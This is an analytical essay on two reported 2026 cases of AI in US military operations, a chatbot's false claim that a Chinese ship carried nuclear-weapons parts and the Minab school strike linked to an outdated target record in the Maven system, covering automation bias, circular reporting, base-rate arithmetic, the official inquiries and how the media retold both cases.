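Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the facts are ambiguous. This is an experienced officer's opinion, and the experiments only partly support it.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator where a display falsely warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who got the warning and responded to it shut the engine down. Most later remembered seeing some other sign of fire, although there had been none.

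In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a much larger group, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either an AI system or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a rapid rollout could produce many users in the riskiest group, with enough experience to find a chatbot useful but too little to have seen it fail badly. However, the participants were members of the public, and their answers had no real consequences.

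Other studies found that people did not trust algorithms too much, or trusted them too little. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared how people in the Netherlands responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. It tested two groups of citizens and then 1,345 civil servants, and none of the three groups followed the algorithm more than the expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse families of benefits fraud, which may have made them more wary.

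Distrust also causes errors. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked national security professionals and ordinary people to make forecasts with advice from an algorithm. The professionals gave the advice less weight, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. An analyst who ignored every flag from a good tool would miss some real weapons shipments, so telling analysts to distrust AI in general would be a mistake.

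In most of these older experiments, the advice was a number or a warning light. A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose and can answer follow-up questions, which may make it more persuasive. The Wharton experiments on "cognitive surrender" did use language models, though not with intelligence analysts. US agencies had warned their own staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, advised treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend." By then, thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that wrote annotated summaries and worked only with unclassified data that was publicly or commercially available. The chatbot in the ship episode also handled secret intercepts, which fewer people could have checked.

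Automation bias may explain the analyst's mistake but probably not the commanders'. They apparently did not know that a machine had produced the claim, so they could not have trusted it because it came from a machine. They trusted a colleague and a familiar kind of document, as military staffs routinely have to do. Shanahan described this danger in the nuclear setting, where leaders might not know that AI was shaping their picture of events. Training commanders to be skeptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had also told them when AI was involved.

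### How one claim can look like several

Once an intelligence report circulates, other people repeat it. A watch officer puts it in a morning summary, a planner copies it onto a slide, and another headquarters mentions it in a request for more information. A commander may then see the nuclear claim in four documents from four offices, all of which depend on one chatbot's answer. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. CNN's sources did not describe this happening in the ship episode, but the report's wide distribution made it possible.

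In the best-known case of one source filling many reports, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed almost 100 reports based on his claims. The laboratories did not exist, but the number of reports had made the evidence look extensive when it depended on one man's honesty.

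AI tools can make the problem worse. If the false report about the ship enters a database that chatbots search, another analyst who asks about the ship may get the nuclear claim back with an official citation. The chatbot and the intelligence report would then appear to agree. Withdrawing the original report does not necessarily remove the summaries that other people or programs have made from it.

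A single chatbot answer can also make unrelated sources seem to support the same conclusion. A reader who learned that the chatbot had used both open-source information and signals intelligence might assume that both kinds of evidence supported the answer. Suppose a website showed that a company sells industrial pumps, and an intercept showed that the company had a shipment on the ship. Both facts could be true and have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The chatbot would have made the connection to nuclear weapons itself, and a long list of sources would not show that the connection was sound.

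### The arithmetic of a rare cargo

Even a very accurate tool gives mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose that one of 10,000 manifests hides weapons parts, and that an AI tool catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent ones. The numbers are invented, and this tool is probably better than any chatbot at the task. It will flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent manifests, and probably the guilty one too. The chance that a flagged manifest hides weapons parts is therefore 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99), or about 0.9%.

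Many people would guess 95%, because they confuse how often the tool catches guilty ships with the chance that a flagged ship is guilty. The two differ because of the base rate, which is how common guilty ships are before anyone considers the evidence. A flag is a very poor reason to board a ship, but the tool is still valuable for deciding which ships to look at more closely. It has reduced 10,000 ships to about 101, each of which is nearly 100 times as likely as before to be the guilty one.

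A second check can shorten the list if it is independent, meaning that it does not tend to make mistakes about the same ships as the first. If it is also as accurate as the first, it will clear about 99 of the 100 innocent ships and probably leave the guilty one on the list. A second check that merely repeats the first result will not clear any ships.

| Evidence against the ship | Chance that it is guilty |
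|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One flag | 0.9% |
| A second flag that repeats the first | 0.9% |
| A second flag that repeats the first half the time and is otherwise independent | 1.8% |
| A second, independent flag | 47% |
| A third, independent flag | 99% |

The row for partial repetition is the most realistic. A second analyst who uses the same chatbot, or who has already read the first analyst's conclusion, is only partly independent. In this example, copying half the time removes almost all the benefit of the second check. Asking a model to review its own answer probably has a similar weakness, because it may misread the item the same way twice.

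The example also leaves out that the analyst may not have picked the Chinese ship at random. If earlier intelligence had already raised the chance that it carried weapons parts to one in 100, a single flag from this tool would raise that chance to about 49%. This assumes that the tool's false alarm rate stays at 1%. If a leading question or an ambiguous cargo raised that rate to 10%, the same flag would raise the chance of weapons parts to only about 9%.

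An independent check in the ship episode required someone to read the manifest and the intercepts without relying on the chatbot's interpretation of them. Nobody can do this for 10,000 ships, but for one ship that armed troops are about to board, it might take a specialist an hour.

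## The strike on the school in Minab and the part AI played in it

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, US cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that answers to its supreme leader. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school and the base shared one compound until a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons directly struck the school building and 12 structures in the IRGC compound, so the missiles probably went where US planners sent them. The mistake was to treat a school as a military target,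 and the argument about AI is about how that happened and why nobody caught it.

Most accounts describe a strike by two Tomahawk missiles. According to Middle East Eye, Iran's foreign ministry called the attack a "double-tap," which usually means a second strike timed to hit survivors and rescuers. But two missiles fired at one building do not show that anyone intended this.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Amnesty gives 156, including more than 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early US reports gave higher figures: at least 165 in Michigan Public (2026) and at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media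 for 182 dead, 168 of them children. Livingstone gives 168 as the total, citing UN and Iranian officials. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people using 168 both for the children and for all the dead. The UN mission's count is the best to use, since it is relatively recent and comes from neither government.

### How a building becomes a target

Commanders choose some targets during the fighting, such as a truck about to launch a missile, while planners choose others, called deliberate targets, in advance. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders say the IRGC base in Minab would have been a deliberate target. It had probably been on a list that US Central Command built up over decades.

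A deliberate target begins as a database record of what a site is and where it is. The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. In 2020, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing defects. Some of the data on targets in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

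A target passes from the database through several offices. The table follows the account in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, which relies on a description by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. The table also adds what Maven, the military's main AI-assisted targeting system, can do at each stage.

| Stage | What people do | What Maven can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A commander asks for possible targets in a particular scenario | No role in public accounts |
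| Target list | Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepts and other sources to list targets, and keep a "no-strike" list of places such as schools | Combine the sources, detect objects in images, suggest and rank targets |
| Weapon | A "weaponeer" matches each target with a munition | Suggest munitions |
| Legal review | A lawyer tells the commander what a strike would mean legally | No role in public accounts |
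| Plan and orders | Staff turn the list into a war plan, and then into orders for units | Let staff plan strikes in a single program |
| After the strike | Analysts judge what the weapon hit and what it achieved | Help to assess the damage |

Albergotti's sources said that reviewers also recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something looks odd. Civilian-harm specialists may estimate how many bystanders a strike would kill. A commander can also order target vetting, the optional check of the intelligence itself. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

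Several of these checks start from the same record, so one wrong entry can get through all of those unless somebody checks current images or searches for the place online. If the record calls a building a naval facility, nobody has a reason to put it on the no-strike list. The lawyer considers whether the military may attack a naval facility and concludes that it may. An estimate of civilian deaths mostly counts people near the building, because the record implies that the people inside it are sailors.

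### What Maven does

Maven is a decision-support system, software that sorts information or proposes options while a person makes the decision. Defense Department policy still requires people to select every target. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in the 2010s to help analysts review huge amounts of video. Google did the early work and withdrew in 2018 after employees objected. Palantir, a US data analytics company, took over and built the current version, the Maven Smart System. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record," a status that secures long-term funding.

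Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting. Staff can plan a strike with Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

Much of the AI in this system is unrelated to chatbots, including some models that detect objects in satellite images. Defense One points out that the parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. Anthropic's Claude was added later. Albergotti says it scans and summarizes documents, and Defense One compares it to a sophisticated interface that makes the rest of the system easier to use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

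The Decoder instead reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. This may confuse the model with the system around it, since other reports say that Maven suggests targets, and the three articles that describe Claude's work in more detail do not say that Claude does. Even so, a model that picks out points of interest or decides which documents to summarize can affect which targets end up on a list without proposing any itself.

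No public account reports that a language model proposed the school as a target or made a false statement about it. The error was already in the database, which listed the building as a military facility.

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus. Its involvement at Minab is therefore unsurprising, and on its own is almost no evidence of the cause, because Maven was also involved in nearly all the strikes that hit real military sites.

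### What reporters found between March and September

Reuters first reported on March 5 that an internal military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). President Trump blamed Iran that month, saying its munitions were inaccurate. On March 11, The New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that outdated targeting data had led US forces to the school. The US officials it cited thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described a common human error in wartime.

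Strong physical evidence supports this account, and anyone with commercial satellite images can check it. A Washington Post analysis, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area in Google Earth images from 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

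One US analyst had noticed the changes and in 2019 logged remarks about the site in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database, so the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with this finding, but Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, traces it to a Bloomberg article of June 26, which the Los Angeles Times probably republished. The Decoder's headline describes "a note saying one was a school," but its text and Torpey's mention only remarks about changes. The difference matters because a note that plainly said "school" should have led someone to put the building on the no-strike list, while a note about new walls might only have prompted another look.

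The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times over the years without updating the record, and that the image they used was seven years old. If that figure is right, the image dates from about 2019 and would already have shown the wall and the play area. In that case it was good enough to raise doubts, and someone either looked at it carelessly or had no earlier image to compare it with.

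In July, CNN reported, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts that the intelligence on some sites was years out of date and needed checking again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency." The Czech weekly Respekt (2026) summarized the CNN report more fully, adding that a senior commander had to approve any such site before it could go on the strike list. Once Trump decided to attack, officers and analysts hurried to update the records of thousands of targets but did not finish. As a result, the intelligence on many sites, including the IRGC base beside the school, was more than ten years old when the war began.

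Until CNN's report, it was possible that nobody with the power to stop the strike had known of any problem. But an alert that a record is old does not show that a building is now a school. If hundreds of records carried the same alert, commanders could have learned very little from it about this one. They could have postponed strikes on every site with an alert, which would have made the first attack smaller, or ordered quick checks on the sites near homes and schools. CNN's sources did not say how many sites had alerts or whether anyone suggested either option.

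On September 18 Bloomberg published the most detailed account of AI's part, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Torpey's summary lists three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

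Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying this, but two people who knew its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. The reply leaves open whether the company ever told users plainly that Maven would not catch old records.

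CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile on whether software warned staff about old records. According to CNN, the Pentagon's software warned that records were old and commanders ignored it. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff relied on software for such warnings but apparently received none. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in one program and staff worked in another, or if senior commanders saw the alerts while their subordinates assumed that any target Maven recommended had passed every check. The difference matters because excessive trust in the software cannot explain why a commander would override its warning.

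### The official inquiries

The military knew early on that it had probably hit the school. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, and Bloomberg's sources said some staff knew within hours. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since.

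CNN's Cohen reported in July that a second, more routine review had never started. This review is the third phase of the damage assessment that the military carries out after a major strike. In the first two phases, the military checks whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. Both were complete within a week and pointed to the United States. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this phase by early July, and that this had never happened before with a notable strike. They also said that Central Command had shared what it learned from interviews with those involved with only a handful of officers, although other commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used the information to avoid the same mistake.

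One of the sources blamed politics. A year earlier, a third-phase review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the DIA's director later lost his job. A US official instead told Cohen that the investigation replaced the third phase because the case needed someone independent of every agency involved in the strike. The official said the delay after April was due to tracing failures that went back years. This is a reasonable argument for an independent inquiry, but not a good reason to withhold practical lessons from commanders during a war.

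The UN mission published its findings in the same week as Bloomberg. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target and acting recklessly while aware of a substantial risk. Torpey says the crime was an indiscriminate attack, but EconoTimes says it was making a civilian object the target of an attack. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability*, had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Recklessness does not require that anyone knew the building was a school, and no public evidence suggests that anyone in the chain of command did.

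In July Trump still had not accepted responsibility. He told Fox News that old intelligence or a US mistake was "possible," but he also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. On October 15 Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay the findings until after the November 3 midterm elections. In Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), one policy analyst said the administration did not want to remind voters of the deaths. The findings were still unpublished on November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether Maven identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported, but the Pentagon has not answered publicly.

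### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Albergotti argues that humans were at fault. People gathered the intelligence, studied the images and maintained the list, and they missed a school that an internet search would have found. He thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. US forces have also hit the wrong target because of bad information without any AI, as when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed sailors. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab.

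This account explains where the false information came from better than it explains why the information went uncorrected until the strike. Albergotti wrote in March, three months before the first report of the missed note and six months before investigators described excessive trust in Maven. His claim that AI would probably have caught the error is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the military had an AI system with access to more than 150 sources, and it recommended the site. The claim may be true of a system designed to look for schools. Petraeus's remark does not settle much either, since nobody has seriously suggested that Maven launched the missiles, and a person can approve a machine's recommendation without examining it.

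Critics who blame AI focus on speed. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month or so. Maven cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmation. Defense One concluded that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review a target, so mistakes are bound to follow.

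Striking more targets tends to produce more mistakes, even if the software makes no errors of its own. If 99.9% of the records on a target list are correct, an attack on 100 targets would probably include no mistakes, but an attack on 1,000 would include one on average, and an attack on 13,000 would include 13. A military that wants to strike ten times as many targets without killing more civilians by mistake needs a list with a tenth of the error rate. Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States improved its list in this way before the war.

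But buildings don't move, so the military had years to check this one. If an analyst needs one hour to compare a site with recent images and search for it online, 25 people could check 1,000 targets in a working week. The full list ran to thousands of sites, and planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Checking them all was still a small job for an organization the size of the Pentagon. Time was short on the first day largely because commanders had not done this work earlier.

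People also made the decisions that removed other safeguards. The administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. Hegseth cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one person instead of ten on Central Command's team. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were in the air. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection program the year before, as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. AI did not require these decisions, but it may have made the cuts seem less dangerous if officials thought software would do part of the checking. No source has reported that they reasoned this way.

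The old record was a more important cause of the strike than Maven. US forces would almost certainly not have fired at the school if someone had corrected the record in 2019, however fast Maven worked. Without Maven, the strike might well have happened anyway, because the wrong record would still have been on the target list beside a genuine naval base, and the base would still have been an attractive target for the first day. But the strike would have been less likely if slower planning had produced a shorter list, or if staff had not expected software to do their checking for them. The evidence from inside the inquiry is too specific to say that AI merely passed the error along, though that evidence is secondhand until the Pentagon publishes its report.

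Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, holds the command responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, according to The Decoder. His criticism applies whether the error came from a DIA record or a Maven suggestion, because commanders have the same duty to check both. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip target vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used vetting, which is optional.

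Shanahan also thinks the problem began long before the war. He said targeting became a "moribund" career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A strict duty to verify is harder to meet when there are too few trained people to do the checks. In March, Shanahan had warned Albergotti that automation bias could cut short "critical human review," and a shortage of targeting specialists makes that more likely.

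The military has responded to the strike by adding more AI. Palantir built features that re-examine the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. These features have already caught some anomalies, according to Torpey. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which would probably have flagged the school in Minab.

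These changes support part of Albergotti's argument, because they show that software can do this kind of checking. They also suggest that the military could have had such software before the war. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. More AI also doesn't automatically reduce civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm.

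Bloomberg's sources said that before the strike, some staff trusted Maven to find outdated records, although it had no such function. The new checks give staff a better reason to trust it, so they may look less carefully for the outdated records it misses.

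## Why the ship and the school were reported together

CNN published Lillis and Cohen's article about the ship on Friday, September 18, 2026, the same day Bloomberg published its account of Maven's part in the Minab strike. By the next afternoon, three Democratic senators had cited both cases in a letter asking for an investigation. News sites and newsletters then mentioned the two together, usually as examples of AI going wrong in the military.

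### Questions about AI at Minab before September

Members of Congress had been asking about AI and the school for six months. The House Democrats who asked about Maven sent their letter on March 12, according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). Common Dreams quoted their questions. Besides the choice of targets, the lawmakers asked whether AI had helped assess intelligence or make legal determinations, and at what point a person reviewed its work.

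Much of the Senate's effort went into getting the Pentagon's findings. A June draft of the annual defense bill would have withheld much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he submitted unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was already pressing for the Minab report. Senators wrote in a July 13 letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), that the reported death toll would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

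Mark Warner and Chris Coons had also raised questions about the military's dealings with AI companies. On March 25, after the administration had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, they and four other senators wrote to six developers of generative AI to ask what rules governed the Pentagon's use of their products (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). On September 16, two days before the ship story, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI might make military targeting too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026).

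The ship episode gave this argument a clearer example of AI error. More than 150 people had died at Minab, but AI's contribution was hard to establish. In the ship episode, CNN's sources directly blamed a chatbot for the false claim, though nobody was hurt. Neither case shows both that AI makes things up and that many people can die as a result, but together they seemed to.

### The senators' letter

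Warner, Reed and Coons are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defense spending subcommittee, respectively. They addressed their letter to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news report, described the letter on September 19, about 25 hours after CNN's article appeared. Targeted News Service carried a news release about the letter from Reed's office, dated September 21, and some outlets covered it only after that.

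The short interval suggests that the senators were reacting to the press rather than to their own inquiry. They may have known more, since all three receive classified briefings, but they cited only "public reports" about Minab and "a public report" about the ship. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), which quoted the letter at length, noted that the senators' material did not independently establish either failure. The letter therefore shows that senior members of Congress took CNN's account seriously, but does not corroborate that account.

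The senators named Special Operations Command Pacific as the headquarters that circulated the false intelligence. They probably based this on their reading of CNN's article, which news outlets interpreted in different ways, rather than on new information.

Most of the senators' wording is careful. They referred to a "potential AI-hallucination" in the ship episode and called both cases "potential mistakes." They wrote that the reports about Minab concerned "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data," which fits what Bloomberg's sources said about Maven. But they also wrote that AI targeting platforms had reportedly "repeatedly generated spurious outputs (based on outdated input data or outright hallucination)," which treats the two cases as variants of one malfunction in one kind of product. No public account describes the chatbot in the ship episode as a targeting platform.

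The senators had three main demands:

- Hegseth and Clayton should give inspectors general, the officials who investigate a department from inside it with some independence, unrestricted access to examine both incidents.
- The investigators should find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had happened without becoming public.
- The public should learn more about the eventual findings.

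The search for undisclosed failures could be the most informative. The ship episode became public because people told reporters about a narrow escape, and the Minab strike was impossible to hide. Two such cases cannot show how often AI misleads the military. Ten false reports would be alarming among 100 that analysts had written with a chatbot, but much less so among 100,000, particularly if analysts working without one made mistakes just as often. Inspectors general could count the false reports written with and without a chatbot, which reporters cannot do from outside.

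The senators also offered an explanation, accusing the agencies of having "prioritized acceleration of AI capability adoption and 'experimentation' over effective governance." As evidence, they cited Hegseth's AI strategy, which treated some safeguards as obstacles, and the administration's revocation of National Security Memorandum 25. That memorandum was the Biden administration's main directive on AI in national security, and it came with the 2024 framework that called for warnings on AI-written intelligence. The senators also mentioned the Pentagon's "harassment" of a leading AI vendor, clearly Anthropic, though they did not name it.

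This explanation fits the ship episode better than it fits the school. The analyst used a chatbot when the military was urging everyone to use AI, and a rule requiring a warning might have made readers of the report more cautious. The wrong record on the school, however, had gone uncorrected since 2016. Hegseth's haste may explain why nobody fixed it in the final weeks before the war, but not why nobody had fixed it earlier.

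The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors." Nobody could meet this standard, because some errors will get past any review. The existing rules are more realistic because they require analysts to show their sources and say how uncertain they are. The senators' standard also would not have protected the school, because people made the decisive error there.

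### How the story changed in retelling

CNN had described preparations to board a ship, but within hours some outlets were describing an attack. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) appeared on the technology site Engadget that evening, with a summary line saying that the United States had "nearly attacked" the ship. Valeš (2026) went further in *Na prahu světové války*, an article for the Czech tabloid Blesk. Its headline asked whether the world had been on the threshold of a world war, and Valeš wrote that planes were already taking off toward the ship. CNN's sources had said only that military planes were in the air. A newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted two days later described the planned boarding as "a military strike on a Chinese ship."

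Whether the US planned to board the ship or attack it affects how close the two countries came to war. A boarding party can inspect a cargo and leave, as US forces did off Sri Lanka in November 2025. China would protest, but both governments could treat the matter as a dispute over maritime law. A strike would probably kill Chinese sailors and be much harder for Beijing to ignore. Still, the writers who chose "attack" were describing a real danger. A boarding can turn violent if the crew resists, and the Navy had fired into the engine room of an Iranian-flagged ship that April before Marines seized it. The Straits Times wrote that the military "came close to boarding" the vessel, which was accurate and still conveyed how serious the episode was.

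One anonymous source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war." Ynet used the phrase in its headline but kept the quotation marks, so readers could tell it was somebody's opinion. Campbell's headline stated what AI had almost done but ended with "report says." The title of Novinky.cz's *AI málem rozpoutala ozbrojený konflikt mezi USA a Čínou* (2026) means "AI nearly unleashed an armed conflict between the United States and China" and includes no attribution.

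Lillis and Cohen did not say whose nuclear weapons program it was when they described the supposed cargo. The Russian site Life.ru, which took the story from the Chinese portal Sohu, linked it to Iran in a headline that meant "The US nearly started a war with China because of an AI error about Iran's nuclear program." Its summary mentioned Iran only as background to the episode. Iran is the most likely buyer, given the place and the war, but this is an inference. More seriously, someone who reads only the headline might think that a chatbot had misjudged the state of Iran's nuclear program, which was a central issue in the war.

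Some retellings gave AI more power than it had. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site, wrote that US forces "began to act on AI's instructions" and that the report had proposed stopping the ship. In CNN's account, the report contained a false finding and people decided what to do about it. InternetUA's error is surprising because its article was otherwise one of the more careful versions and tracked how many sources supported each claim. For example, it noted that a single source had said such errors were not isolated. In Kalaycı's version, hallucinations had become widespread in the intelligence community.

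Reports about the school changed in the same direction. The text of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) fairly summarized Bloomberg's article, describing AI as one of several contributing factors. Despite the headline, the Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything, and its unpublished inquiry did not blame AI alone. Vesti, the site of a Russian state television channel, wrote in a subheading that the United States had used AI "to kill 168 schoolgirls," although the article quoted Bloomberg's finding that a series of small wrong decisions led to the strike. APA, an Azerbaijani news agency, wrote in *US used AI in preparation for attack on school in Iran's Minab* (2026) that the military relied on AI "when deciding to strike an elementary school." This implies that the planners knew it was a school, which no public evidence supports.

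Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) shows that a short version could be dramatic without distorting the story. It put the bad data in the headline and described AI-assisted targeting as a contributing factor in the strike.

These changes also made the cases look more alike. The newsletter that Sommer reposted described the out-of-date databases at Minab as "AI-linked," although the main record came from an old database that people updated by hand. Readers who saw the boarding described as a strike and the old database described as an AI system could easily conclude that the same technology had failed twice and that only luck had saved the ship.

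Some publishers used AI to illustrate these stories. Life.ru illustrated the ship story with a picture its editors had made with ChatGPT, and EconoTimes showed the ruined school in an AI-generated image. Both labeled the pictures. An AI image was still a poor choice for the school, because real photographs of the damage exist and President Trump had suggested that images of American missile fragments might be fake.

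### Ordinary errors or superintelligence

The ship episode also became part of an older argument about which dangers from AI deserve attention. In The Guardian, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender used it to argue that unreliable AI in high-stakes settings deserves more attention than superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Both helped write a well-known 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots" because they produce fluent text without understanding it.

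The episode suits their argument well. The chatbot gave one wrong answer about a cargo, and an analyst and a military staff turned that error into a dangerous situation. This did not require the chatbot to have goals of its own or any unusual ability. A government that worried only about extremely capable systems could have missed this danger, since it came from a routine office task.

One reply is that the two concerns do not have to compete. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2025 in three experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments measured public opinion, whereas an inspector general's office has a limited number of investigators and must choose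 what to examine first.

Another reply is that a chatbot's mistakes in 2026 reveal little about what later systems will be able to do. A model that misreads a manifest can still lead to a much more dangerous one. Improvement may not even remove the problem that Gebru and Bender describe, because people tend to check a tool less and trust it with more important work as it becomes more reliable. The ship episode is therefore good evidence that unreliable AI in the military already deserves serious attention, but it gives little reason to pay less attention to superintelligence.

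### The two cases compared

| | Ship episode | Minab strike |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | A chatbot; the model is not public | Maven, a decision-support system that combines data and recommends targets, with a language model among its parts |
| Type of error | A false statement about a cargo | An outdated record that the system passed on as a recommended target |
| Source of the false information | The chatbot, which combined open-source material and intercepts | A US intelligence database that people maintained |
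| Checks that failed | The analyst did not notice the error, and the report went out | Staff reviewed the site repeatedly without correcting the record; commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence |
| Check that worked | Officials examined the report just before the planned boarding | None |
| Result | No boarding and no known casualties | More than 150 people dead, most of them children |
| Evidence for the event | Four unnamed sources in one CNN article | Satellite images, missile fragments, a UN mission and several news investigations |
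| Evidence for AI's part | The same CNN article | Officials who described an unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg |

The last two rows show a difference that the paired reports tended to hide. There is no reasonable doubt that missiles struck the school or that the building had long since stopped being part of the base. The dispute there is about how much AI mattered. All the evidence for the ship episode comes from one article. But if the article is right that the episode happened, it is probably also right that a chatbot was involved, because the sources gave that as the reason for calling off the boarding.

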